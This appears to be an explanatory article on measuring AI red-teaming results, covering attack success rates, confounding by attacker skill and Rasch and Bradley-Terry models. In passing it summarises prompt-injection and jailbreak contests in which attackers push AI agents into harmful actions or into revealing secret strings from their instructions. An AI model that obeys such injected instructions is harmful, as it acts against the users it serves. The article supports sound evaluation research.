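# Jointly estimating attacker skill and model robustness in adversarial evaluations

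## What an adversarial evaluation records

In an adversarial evaluation, somebody deliberately tries to make an AI model misbehave. The headline result is usually an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked, and people routinely compare these rates to argue that one model is safer than another. But a high rate can result from a weak model, skilled attackers, or both. Joint estimation tries to separate these effects by using the full list of who attacked which model, and with what result, to estimate each attacker's skill and each model's robustness.

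Most people call this kind of testing red teaming. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as an organised search for an AI system's flaws and weak points, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, adds that dedicated "red teams" usually do the work, and that the flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. In practice, people use the term for nearly any AI testing. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, objects to this and treats red teaming as a single phase of a broader testing process.

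The testers vary just as much. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public red teaming, in which members of the public try out a system and need no expertise in adversarial testing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, contrasts two ways to divide fifty hours of testing. Fifty testers can each spend an hour trying every kind of attack, or five experts can each spend ten hours on one kind. The fifty testers cover more kinds of attack, but the experts produce attacks hard enough to distinguish between very robust models. The two groups are therefore unlikely to report the same success rate on the same model.

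### The parts of one record

Each row of data from an adversarial evaluation records the attacker (a person, a team or another AI model), the target, the goal, the attempt, the judge and the outcome the judge decided.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports on a three-week public contest in which 464 attackers attacked 13 AI models on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. The models acted as agents, doing jobs such as sorting email or fixing code. Attackers had 41 goals, 37 of which count in the final results. Each goal was to make an agent take one specific harmful action, such as getting an email assistant to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read.

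The target includes the model, the filters around it and the settings it runs with, all of which can greatly affect the success rate. According to Anthropic's own figures, as reported by VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate over 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking and without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Small technical choices also affect the rate. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one automated attack on one small Llama model under several reasonable set-ups and got success rates between 71% and 85%. The rate fell to 47% when they dropped the system message (the standing instructions placed before the user's text). The organisers of the Gray Swan contest asked vendors to switch their filters off,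 so its records cover the models without them.

The measured success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the contest, an attacker sent an attack, saw the response, and only then chose whether to submit it for judging. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Three quarters of the attempts therefore never reached a judge, and the published rate counts them as failures. The overall success rate is 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions.

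In most cases, the judge combined a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action with an AI model that scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that included hiding the attack from the user. Every score had to clear 7. The outcome is a single yes or no. Judges make mistakes, and a strict judge and a lenient one will produce different success rates from identical responses.

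*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) includes most of these parts in its questions for anyone planning an exercise: which system is tested, which vulnerability is targeted, what counts as success, and how many team members come from inside and how many from outside. Results tend to leave out the team's makeup. Combining the rows into one success rate per model removes the attacker column, which makes it impossible to estimate attacker skill.

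### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is a number of successes divided by a number of something else. Two choices for the something else are common: attempts, and goals. The rate per attempt is the share of all tries that succeeded. The rate per goal is the share of goals that anybody achieved at least once. The most and least robust models in the contest come out like this:

| Target | Attempts | Rate per attempt | Goals achieved at least once | Rate per goal |
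|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 12,000 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 19,600 | 8.5% | 37 of 37 | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was seventeen times as easy to break by the first measure and almost three times as easy by the second. Both figures are correct. A success rate of half a percent over 12,000 attempts is roughly 60 successes. If all 60 had been on one goal, the rate per attempt would have been the same, but the rate per goal would have been under 3%. The rate per goal also tends to rise as attackers keep trying, since a goal counts as achieved after one success, even in thousands of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro drew more attempts.

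With enough attempts, the rate per goal stops distinguishing targets. This happened in an earlier and bigger Gray Swan contest, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded some 62,000 times, or in 3.4% of attempts. Every model failed at least once on every goal, so every model's rate per goal was 100%. The paper ranks the models by a third measure, successes per user session.

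Researchers do not agree on a default denominator for the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, whereas studies of jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) generally report a share of goals. They also found that papers often leave the definition ambiguous. Readers can't interpret an attack success rate of 30% without knowing the denominator.

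### Three uses for the same data

Sometimes red teaming is only meant to find examples of failure. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof" because one convincing transcript is enough to show that a failure can happen, whether the attacker was skilled or lucky. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) goes further and argues that red teaming exists to improve a product, and that teams should not treat it as a hunt for as many breaks as possible. The success rate is almost irrelevant for this purpose.

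Other evaluations rank the targets, and a reader who picks a model from such a ranking relies on the numbers being comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a leaderboard on December 1, 2026 that combines four public evaluations with the firm's own test of whether a model still refuses under common adversarial techniques. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ranks models by results from live attackers. In its contest of November 16 to 27, 2026, attackers' success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

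Contests also rank the attackers. HackerOne and Hack The Box, two security companies, ran one over ten days in September 2025, with 11 tasks and 217 active players. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, found that about 98% of those players solved the introductory task and about 34% solved the final one, so the final task was better at separating strong players from weak ones. Contests often offer prize money. Gray Swan's relaunched contest offers $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

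An evaluation can find failures without comparable numbers, but it needs them to rank attackers or models, and these two goals conflict somewhat. Zou and colleagues describe a prize pool of $171,800 that rewarded total breaks, speed and being first. Attackers who are paid per break have good reason to concentrate on whichever model breaks most easily. This works for the attacker leaderboard but leaves uneven data about the models. Dziemian and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by giving the models random false names for each participant, although participants could still switch freely once they had a sense of which model was weak.

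### Odds and log-odds

Percentages are an awkward scale for these comparisons, because they bunch up near 0% and 100%. Statisticians usually move to log-odds instead. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that: ln(p / (1 − p)) for a chance p. To go back from log-odds x to a chance, use 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the logistic formula. Five values are worth remembering:

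| Chance of success | Odds | Log-odds (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.14 | −2 |
| 27% | 0.37 | −1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 | +1 |
| 88% | 7.3 | +2 |

Each step down the table multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the steps are equal in log-odds but not in percentage points. The step from 12% to 27% is 15 points, and the step from 27% to 50% is 23.

An attacker whose success rate rises from 50% to 60% gains 0.4 in log-odds, while one whose rate rises from 1% to 11% gains 2.5, about six times as much. The larger gain reflects a larger practical change. At 1%, the first success takes a hundred independent attempts on average, and at 11% it takes nine. Going from 50% to 60% only reduces the average from 2 attempts to 1.7. The same applies near 100%, where a ten-point change in the attacker's success rate changes the defender's small success rate by a large factor.

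Most published rates are low, so the choice of scale matters. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by eight percentage points, or 2.9 in log-odds. The same eight points between 46% and 54% would be a gap of only 0.3. A rate of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds, so a target that nobody has broken cannot be placed on the log-odds scale from its raw rate alone.

### The rate and the chance behind it

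An attack success rate measures how often past attempts succeeded, but people usually want to know how likely the next attempt is to succeed. The two can differ even for a single attack on a single model, since AI models often respond differently to the same input. A recorded success is therefore one draw from a probability that nobody observes directly. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models those attacks had broken, many failed the second time.

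Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the general point with an invented case in which one attack method succeeds 65% of the time in a test and another 40%. The first clearly did better in that test, but inferring that it is the better method assumes that the two percentages estimate comparable quantities. They liken a careless comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. In their account, saying what a success rate estimates requires specifying a criterion for success, a distribution of goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the resources and information available. On any natural reading, those conditions also include the attackers. If so, a target has a separate underlying success rate for each attacker pool, the set of attackers who take part, rather than a single rate.

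Even with all of that fixed, a sample gives only an approximate estimate of the chance of success. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes on 150 prompts, where the observed rate is 50% and the 95% interval for the underlying chance runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. They report that test sets of 100 to 500 prompts are typical, so many published differences between models could be noise. Even zero successes in 200 independent attempts is compatible with an underlying chance of about 1.5%.

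Performance on the tested items can also differ from performance on the wider class they stand for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication about ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to know and needs wider intervals. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

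The goals in a red-teaming exercise are a sample in this sense. So are the attackers, though this is easier to forget. For goals that involved agents using software tools, Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. The standard formula gives an interval about that narrow for 90,000 independent attempts. But the attempts were not independent. The paper reports that a small number of skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results, so a rerun with different people could easily land outside the interval. Results were similarly uneven in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, where 1,179 of the 4,508 attackers produced all 157,308 breaks.

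Dziemian and colleagues nonetheless argue that their ranking reflects the models. Most targets faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and they found no clear correlation between a target's success rate and how many people had attacked it. This is reasonable evidence that the number of attackers doesn't explain the ranking, but their skill still might, since a target faces a harder test if its attackers include the best few. Timing can matter as well. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its success rate, presumably because the attackers had already practised on the other targets. A higher success rate can therefore reflect a weaker target or better attackers.

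## How attacker skill can distort a comparison between models

Statisticians call this problem confounding. Attacker skill confounds a comparison between two targets when it affects the chance of success and when one target's attempts come from a more skilled mix of attackers than the other's. The case against comparing raw success rates runs as follows:

1. The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on who makes it.
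2. Skilled attackers account for a larger share of the attempts on some targets than on others.
3. So a difference between two raw rates mixes a difference in robustness with a difference in attackers.

The third line follows from the first two by arithmetic, so only the first two need evidence. Both must hold, because if all attackers were equally skilled, it wouldn't matter who attacked which target, and if every target faced the same mix of attackers, none would get a harder test.

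### An example in which the more robust model looks worse

Suppose experts break target A 73% of the time and target B 50% of the time, while novices break A 27% of the time and B 12%. B resists both groups better. Now let A receive 20 attempts from experts and 80 from novices, and let B receive the reverse. The expected successes are:

| Target | From experts | From novices | Raw success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
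| A | 14.6 of 20 | 21.6 of 80 | 36% |
| B | 40 of 80 | 2.4 of 20 | 42% |

Anyone who sees only the last column will pick A as the safer model. Statisticians know this kind of reversal as Simpson's paradox.

A target's raw attack success rate is the average of each attacker group's chance of breaking it, weighted by the group's share of the attempts. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, derive the same formula for ordinary benchmarks, with levels of question difficulty in place of groups of attackers. In one of their cases, overall image recognition accuracy was 77% on the original benchmark and 69% on a version with more hard images. The two totals can't show how much of the drop came from the harder images and how much from changes in the model.

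The separate rates let us calculate the effects of robustness and attacker skill individually. If B had faced A's mix of attackers, its expected rate would have been 19.6%. B's greater robustness therefore lowers its rate by 16.6 points compared with A's, but its more skilled attackers raise it by 22.8 points, so B's rate is about six points higher overall.

Collecting more data does not remove confounding by attacker skill. With 100 attempts per target, a six-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 attempts per target and attackers assigned in the same proportions, chance could no longer explain the gap, but B would still look worse. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) faults earlier critiques of success rates for not identifying which gaps in the evidence more data can close. Addressing confounding requires changing which attackers test which models,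 or recording those assignments and adjusting for them.

### Evidence for the two premises

The cleanest test of the first premise is to have every attacker face the same targets. The Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a 2025 contest, did this. Five university teams built automated attackers, and five others built coding assistants meant to resist them. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that each attacker held 200 conversations with each target in every tournament, and that an attack succeeded if the target produced insecure code or helped with a cyberattack. In the third tournament, the best attacker succeeded against the second-placed target in 65.5% of conversations, while the lowest-ranked attacker never succeeded against it.

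Off-the-shelf models used as attackers also vary widely. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight of them against the same two Llama targets. Their success rates against the larger target ranged from 1.67% to 13%, so the first premise, that attackers differ in skill, seems safe.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how people run the evaluation. It was false by design in the Nova contest, but it is more plausible where attackers choose their own targets, as in a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports 65 attacking teams and 44 targets. The teams tried 1,186 of the 2,860 possible pairings, or 41%.

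This shows that attackers spread themselves unevenly, but not that the unevenness involved skill. If strong and weak teams had skipped targets in the same proportions, the raw success rates would still be fair. Checking this requires a log of who attacked what, which a single success rate per model leaves out. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often cannot repair an unfair comparison afterwards unless the original experiment kept very detailed records.

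### What random and balanced assignment fix

One remedy is to assign targets to attackers instead of letting them choose. In a balanced design, each attacker makes the same number of attempts on every target, while in a randomised design, evaluators assign targets at random. Either design removes the second premise. If experts and novices each make half of the attempts on each target in the example, A's raw rate is 50% and B's is 31%, which is the right order.

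Randomisation balances the attacker pools only on average, and it works less well when a few people produce most of the attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 324 crowdworkers to models without telling them which model they had. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, so one model could have faced a harder test by chance. The researchers named attacker ability as a possible confounder, but their main results held after they adjusted for it with a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each attacker a separate baseline.

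Even perfect balance leaves the size of the gap undetermined. With experts only, A and B differ by 23 percentage points. With novices only, they differ by 15, and with an even mix by 19. None of these is the true gap, since each belongs to a particular attacker pool. (In log-odds, the gap is 1 for experts and 1 for novices, which is a reason to prefer that scale.)

The order of the targets carries over from one pool to another in this example because B is better against everyone. Real targets are not always so obliging. These are the success rates against the top two targets in the third Nova tournament:

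| Attacker's final rank | First-placed target | Second-placed target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.5% | 65.5% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 18% |
| 3 | 7% | 1% |
| 4 | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | 3% | 0% |
| Average of all five | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Average without the top attacker | 7.1% | 5% |

The first-placed target held up much better against the strongest attacker, and the second-placed target held up better against the three weakest. Without the winning team, the two targets would have swapped places on raw success rate. The difference between their averages is small enough to be chance with or without that team, but the 21-point gap in the top row is not. The ranking therefore depended on which attackers took part, even though the design was balanced.

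*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* contains a weaker hint of the same pattern. Six of its eight attackers broke the smaller Llama model more often, while the other two, including the strongest, broke the larger one more often. Most of these differences are within the margin of error.

Balanced assignment therefore gives a fair ranking for the attackers who took part. Applying that ranking to other attackers requires assuming that the order of the targets doesn't depend on who attacks them.

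### A jump from 22% to over 90%

Comparisons over time are harder because both the attackers and the targets can change. *ASTRA* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack system that Purdue University's team entered in the Nova contest. On requests for help with malicious cyber activity, the system's success rate against a target labelled Blue-C rose from 22% in the second tournament to over 90% in the third.

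The Purdue team replaced its attack system between the two tournaments. Someone who didn't know this might conclude from the two numbers that Blue-C had become much less robust. Xu and colleagues credit the new attack system for the rise, and they are probably right that it explains a lot of it, but exactly how much is difficult to say for several reasons.

Blue-C may not have been the same team's entry in both tournaments. The organisers shuffled the targets' identities each time, so the Purdue team matched targets across tournaments by the wording of their refusals. This method is sensible, but it fails if a defending team rewrote its refusals or two teams used similar ones.

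Even if the match is right, Blue-C had probably changed. Amazon's rules allowed both sides to improve their systems between tournaments, though not during one. Sahai and colleagues report that defending teams trained on attacks from earlier rounds and that the targets became steadily safer. The difference between the two rates reflects changes in both Blue-C and the attack system, so it understates the new attack system's improvement if Blue-C followed this trend and overstates it if Blue-C got weaker.

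The choice of judge may also have affected these results. The Purdue team relied on its own AI judge rather than on human annotators, who it found struggled with obscure threats. The organisers used panels of three human experts. By their count, successes of this type across the whole contest fell from 237 in the second tournament to 178 in the third, and no attacker got more than 38 in its 200 conversations with any one target. The count leaves out conversations that had already produced insecure code. A rate above 90% could be consistent with these figures if the Purdue system used only 40 or so of its 200 conversations with Blue-C for such requests. Otherwise, its judge probably counted some attacks as successes that the humans would have rejected. On the contest's other task, writing secure code, the success rate against Blue-C fell by about 20%. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly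 to mistakes by their own judge, and mistakes of that size could also inflate a rate.

The same team ran a better-controlled test in practice rounds before the third tournament. The team attacked the targets with and without one component of the new system, and the component raised success rates by 6% to 39%. The targets were the same, so the difference came from the attacker.

Another team's results moved in the opposite direction. *RedTWIZ* (2025) reports that its score fell from 27.83% in the first tournament to 12.29% in the third, although its developers had added new attack strategies and a planner to choose among them. The score is a success rate, reduced when successful attacks resemble each other. It most likely fell because the targets improved faster than the attacker did. Sahai and colleagues also saw large swings in the rankings between tournaments. They attribute the swings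 to defending teams training on the attacks that had worked best in the previous tournament, so an attacker that did well in one tournament faced harder targets in the next.

### Scoring by totals

The SaTML contest ranked both sides by totals. Each target was a chatbot with a secret string in its instructions, and attackers had to extract the secret. A team that succeeded received

(max(0, 1050 − 50c) + b) × 0.85ⁿ

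points, where c is the number of scored chats the team used on that target, b is a bonus for being early (normally 200, 100 or 50 points for the first three teams), and n is the number of teams that have broken the target so far. In the organisers' example, two teams break a target. The first uses three chats and gets (1050 − 150 + 200) × 0.85², or about 795 points. The second uses five and gets about 650. An attacker's final score was the sum over all targets except its two worst. This made up for the fact that teams scored nothing on their own entries, of which they could have two. Targets were simpler to rank: the fewer teams that broke one, the better it did.

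The factor 0.85ⁿ, where n is the number of teams that extract a secret, roughly adjusts for difficulty. A secret that only one team extracts keeps 85% of its value. Debenedetti and colleagues count 610 successful pairings of a team with a target, or about 14 per target, and a secret that 14 teams extract keeps only 10%. So attackers earned more for breaking robust targets.

The ranking of targets did not adjust for attacker skill, so a break by the eventual winner counted exactly as much as a break by a beginner. It also ignored how many teams had attacked each target. If 10 teams attack one target and 3 break it, while 40 teams attack another and 4 break it, the first ranks higher because it has fewer breaks, even though it stopped 70% of its attackers and the second stopped 90%.

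Totals are fair when every attacker attacks every target under the same limits, because the total is then the average multiplied by a constant. When pairings are missing, each missing one counts as a failed attack. That is defensible for awarding prizes, since every team could attack any rival's target and deciding where to spend time was part of the competition, but it is a poor way to measure skill or robustness. A strong team with one free afternoon can finish behind a mediocre team that works all week, and a target can score well because teams thought it too tedious to attack.

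Contest scores can also include things other than robustness. In the first Nova tournament, one target resisted 87.1% of attacks, the second-best rate of the five, but finished fourth. It had lost about a quarter of its usefulness on harmless requests, which the scoring formula penalised heavily. The penalty was a reasonable way to discourage models that refuse everything, but the final standings therefore don't rank the targets by robustness alone.

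### Running the same attacks on every model

One good way to keep using raw rates is to write down one set of attacks and run it on every target. Every target then faces the same mix of attackers, no attacker chooses a target, and anyone can repeat the test. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes widely used frameworks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench as working roughly like this, with fixed prompts and a single pass. A developer who wants to know whether version 2 of a model resists a given set of 500 attacks better than version 1 did can simply compare the raw rates, without estimating anyone's skill.

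Results from a fixed suite of attacks can mislead when people read them as a measure of general robustness, because the suite acts like a single attacker who never learns, and defenders can prepare for it. Xu and colleagues re-implemented 17 recent attacks and found that the latest defences, including their own, blocked them easily. Their adaptive system still succeeded more than half of the time overall against the Nova targets. They had an interest in showing that contrast, and they used their own judge to score at least some of the results, but the SaTML contest showed a similar pattern. Some of its defences seemed robust against simple attacks but failed when teams tailored attacks to them, and attackers broke all 44 defences at least once.

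Attacks can also be too weak to distinguish between targets. Shen and colleagues tested a deliberately minimal defence over thirty rounds. It got a perfect score without blocking anything, because the model behind it refused every attack. To address this, their platform records what stopped each attack. It also sends blocked attacks to the underlying model, without delivering the reply, to see whether they would have worked. This measures an attack's strength independently of the defence.

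How the attacks in the suite were chosen also matters. If they were collected because they had broken target A, then A will tend to look worse than it would against fresh attacks, even though both targets face identical prompts. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues describe a similar bias in benchmarks built from questions that earlier systems got wrong. They show that reweighting by difficulty can recover a model's score on the original benchmark, provided that the questions at each level of difficulty are still a fair sample of the original ones at that level. Attacks collected by breaking one model are unlikely to meet that condition.

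## Modelling success as skill minus robustness

The success rates of the experts and novices against targets A and B come from a simple formula. Give each attacker a skill s and each target a robustness r, and let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. Then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s − r

or, solved for the chance, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − r))). An attacker whose skill equals the target's robustness succeeds half of the time. With a skill of +1 for experts and −1 for novices, and a robustness of 0 for A and 1 for B, the formula reproduces all four percentages:

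| Attacker | Skill | Log-odds and chance against A | Log-odds and chance against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | +1 | 1 (73%) | 0 (50%) |
| Novice | −1 | −1 (27%) | −2 (12%) |

B is one unit more robust than A. Either group alone is enough to show this, since the log-odds of success fall by 1 from A to B for both experts and novices. The raw success rates, 36% against A and 42% against B, made B look less robust only because B faced mostly experts.

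Only the difference between skill and robustness affects the prediction, so adding 5 to all four values would change nothing. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero. Here A's robustness is set to 0, so a robustness of 1 means one unit above A. This leaves three free numbers to account for four percentages, so the data could contradict the model. Given the other three percentages, 73%, 50% and 27%, the model predicts that novices break B 12% of the time. If they broke it 30% of the time, no choice of skills and robustnesses would fit all four.

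Fitting the model means adjusting the skill and robustness values until the predicted number of successes matches the observed number for every attacker and every target. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* (2009), from a maker of software for such models, gives this condition for the best-fitting (maximum-likelihood) values. In the example, the expected successes are 36.2 on A, 42.4 on B, 54.6 by experts and 24 by novices. These totals and the number of attempts in each pairing are enough to recover the whole table. The calculation is a logistic regression with one coefficient for each attacker and one for each target.

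### Exams and taste tests

The formula is much older than AI red teaming. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published it in a 1960 book about intelligence and attainment tests. Rasch, in *An Individual-Centered Approach to Item Analysis with Two Categories of Answers*, applied it to 1,094 Danish army recruits who had completed number sequences and taken apart geometric shapes. In his version, the odds of a correct answer are the person's ability multiplied by the question's easiness:

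p / (1 − p) = ability × easiness

A person with ability 2 has 6 to 1 odds, or an 86% chance, of correctly answering a question with easiness 3. Rasch defined difficulty as 1 divided by easiness, so the log-odds equal log ability minus log difficulty. In an adversarial evaluation, attackers replace the test-takers and targets replace the questions. Skill is then log ability, and robustness is log difficulty.

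Rasch conceded that splitting the odds into two factors was a bold and possibly artificial assumption. He couldn't check it directly, because people start to recognise a question after seeing it several times. But the assumption let him compare two questions without knowing anything about the abilities of the people who answered them.

The same trick works on targets A and B. Suppose that an attacker tries each target once and breaks exactly one of them. For an expert, the chance of breaking only A is 0.73 × 0.50, or about 0.37, and the chance of breaking only B is 0.27 × 0.50, or about 0.13. For a novice, the two chances are about 0.24 and 0.09. In both cases, the broken target is A 73% of the time. The attacker's skill has cancelled out:

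chance that it was A = e^(−r_A) / (e^(−r_A) + e^(−r_B))

An evaluator could therefore mix experts and novices in any proportion, discard everyone who broke both targets or neither, and still estimate the gap in robustness correctly. This is the best argument for the model, because comparisons across attacker pools require it. However, the cancellation is a property of the formula, and Andrich warns in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978) that it doesn't guarantee the same values in different real populations. Analysts therefore still have to describe whom they tested.

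Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the formula in 1952 from a different problem, which was how to rank things that have no natural measuring scale, such as the taste of food. A taster receives two samples and picks one. Each item has a positive "worth" π, and the chance of picking item i over item j is

π_i / (π_i + π_j)

*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) works through a taste test of four variations of one product. The second variation has an estimated worth of 0.52 and the third 0.23, so the model predicts that tasters will prefer the second 69% of the time. They did so in 46 of 63 comparisons, or 73%. Nobody compared the third variation with the fourth, but the model predicts a 62% preference for the third, based on how each did against the others. Bradley notes that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess players in 1929.

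The odds of picking i over j are π_i / π_j, so the log-odds are ln π_i − ln π_j, which is again one number minus another. Andrich showed that Rasch's equation has the same structure, with a person in place of the second item. The first model can compare any two items, such as two players in a chess tournament, while Rasch's compares people only with items, such as the questions in an exam. Attack records resemble exam results because attackers attack only targets.

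Stanford's *Rasch models*, a set of course notes on sports statistics, describes the Rasch model as a Bradley-Terry model in which each side only attacks or only defends. In its baseball example, a baseline of −1.10, plus 0.25 for the batter Mike Trout and −0.30 for the pitcher Clayton Kershaw, gives log-odds of −1.15, or a 24% chance of a hit. Good pitchers have negative values, so the pitcher's value is added rather than subtracted.

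The distinction between skill and robustness matters when an AI model is an attacker in some records and a target in others, because it then needs a value for each. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model would give it a single strength, which assumes that good attackers are also hard to break. A single strength makes more sense on a leaderboard like Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers and every model plays the same role. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) writes the single-strength version as a difference between two models' strengths, with one model's strength set to 0.

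The exact shape of the curve is partly a matter of convenience. An older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic formula, and Andrich notes that the two give probabilities within 0.01 of each other once the units match. That difference is negligible for an exam question that half the class gets right, but many attack success rates are themselves below 0.01. When the logistic curve gives an attacker a 0.5% chance, the matching normal curve gives about 0.1%, so two analysts using different curves could differ fivefold about a very robust target even if they agree about every target near 50%.

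### Fixed prompts in place of people

Stanford AIMS Lab reverses the roles. In its textbook, the target is the test-taker, each fixed attack prompt is a question, and a correct answer means resisting the attack:

chance of resisting = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the target's robustness, b is the strength of the prompt, and a is a slope, which can be set to 1 for now. The log-odds that the attack succeeds are then b − θ, with the prompt's strength in place of the attacker's skill. *The Five 'S's to Rasch Measurement*, from raschmeas.info, notes that one can swap ability and difficulty throughout the theory without changing anything.

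The same algebra applies whether the attackers are people or the attacks are fixed prompts, but the parameters mean different things. A person's skill includes everything they contribute to the attack, including persistence and the ability to learn from a refusal, and robustness means resistance to people who adapt. With fixed prompts, the skill term is the strength of a particular text, and robustness means resistance to that collection of texts.

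Fixed prompts are much easier to work with because evaluators who know each prompt's strength can score a new model on the same collection without estimating everything again. They can also choose each prompt to match the current estimate of the target's robustness. According to the textbook, this kind of adaptive testing reduces the number of prompts needed by half to two thirds.

A list of prompts can represent a human attacker if the attacker writes the whole list before seeing any replies and sends all of it to every target. Few people attack this way, because they can read a refusal and change their approach. Replaying a successful prompt against a second target shows whether it also works on that target, but its writer would have adjusted it to the second target's replies. Saved prompts will therefore often understate how well a person would do against a new target.

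Even when an attacker works from a list, a single skill value may not describe their results. Suppose an attacker picks at random between a prompt of strength +3 and one of strength −3. Against a target with robustness 0, they succeed 50% of the time, the same as an attacker with skill 0. Against a target with robustness 1, the strong prompt works 88% of the time and the weak one 2%, for an average of 45%. An attacker with skill 0 would succeed 27% of the time. If we assumed this attacker had a single skill value, we would estimate that the second target is 0.2 units more robust than the first, when the true difference is 1.

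### Adding goals, slopes, floors and ceilings

Some goals are harder to achieve than others, and skilled attackers may seek out the hard ones. If the records include the goal of each attempt, the model can subtract a difficulty d for it:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s − r − d

An expert with skill +1 who pursues a goal of difficulty 2 on target A has log-odds of −1, so their chance falls from 73% to 27%. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, describes a general version in which each side can have several components whose strengths add up. The RedTeam Arena leaderboard ranks players, models and target phrases together using a form of this version that is updated as results arrive.

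An additive model needs far fewer estimates than a model with a separate term for every combination of attacker, target and goal. The Gray Swan contest had 464 attackers, 13 targets and 37 counted goals, or 223,184 combinations, and its roughly 272,000 attempts averaged about 1.2 per combination. The additive model needs only 514 numbers, two of which the analyst can fix to set the zero points of the scales. It assumes that a goal's difficulty, in log-odds, is the same on every target. A developer who trains a model specifically to refuse help with weapons, for example, will break that assumption.

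Targets may also differ in how much the attacker's skill matters. The two-parameter model from item response theory, the family of exam models to which Rasch's belongs, gives each question a slope, also called its discrimination. Applied to targets, it becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(s − r)

where k is the target's slope. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, use this model for questions meant to be easy for people and hard for AI models. They explain that a person whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance whatever the slope. A slope near zero describes a question, such as an ambiguous one, on which extra skill hardly helps.

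When targets have different slopes, their order can depend on who attacks. Suppose target A has robustness 0 and slope 1, and target C has robustness 0.5 and slope 3. Novices break A 27% of the time and C only 1%, while experts break A 73% of the time and C 82%. C therefore does worse against experts despite its higher robustness value. The order of the top two targets in the third Nova tournament also depended on the attacker, as it would if the second-placed target had a steeper slope.

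With slopes, the attacker's skill therefore no longer cancels when two targets are compared, so the model loses its main attraction. Which target is more robust may depend on the attacker's skill. Robustness also becomes harder to interpret. It is the skill at which an attacker would succeed half of the time. If the pool as a whole breaks a target in 0.5% of attempts, that skill may be far higher than any participant's, and a small error in the slope then greatly changes the robustness estimate.

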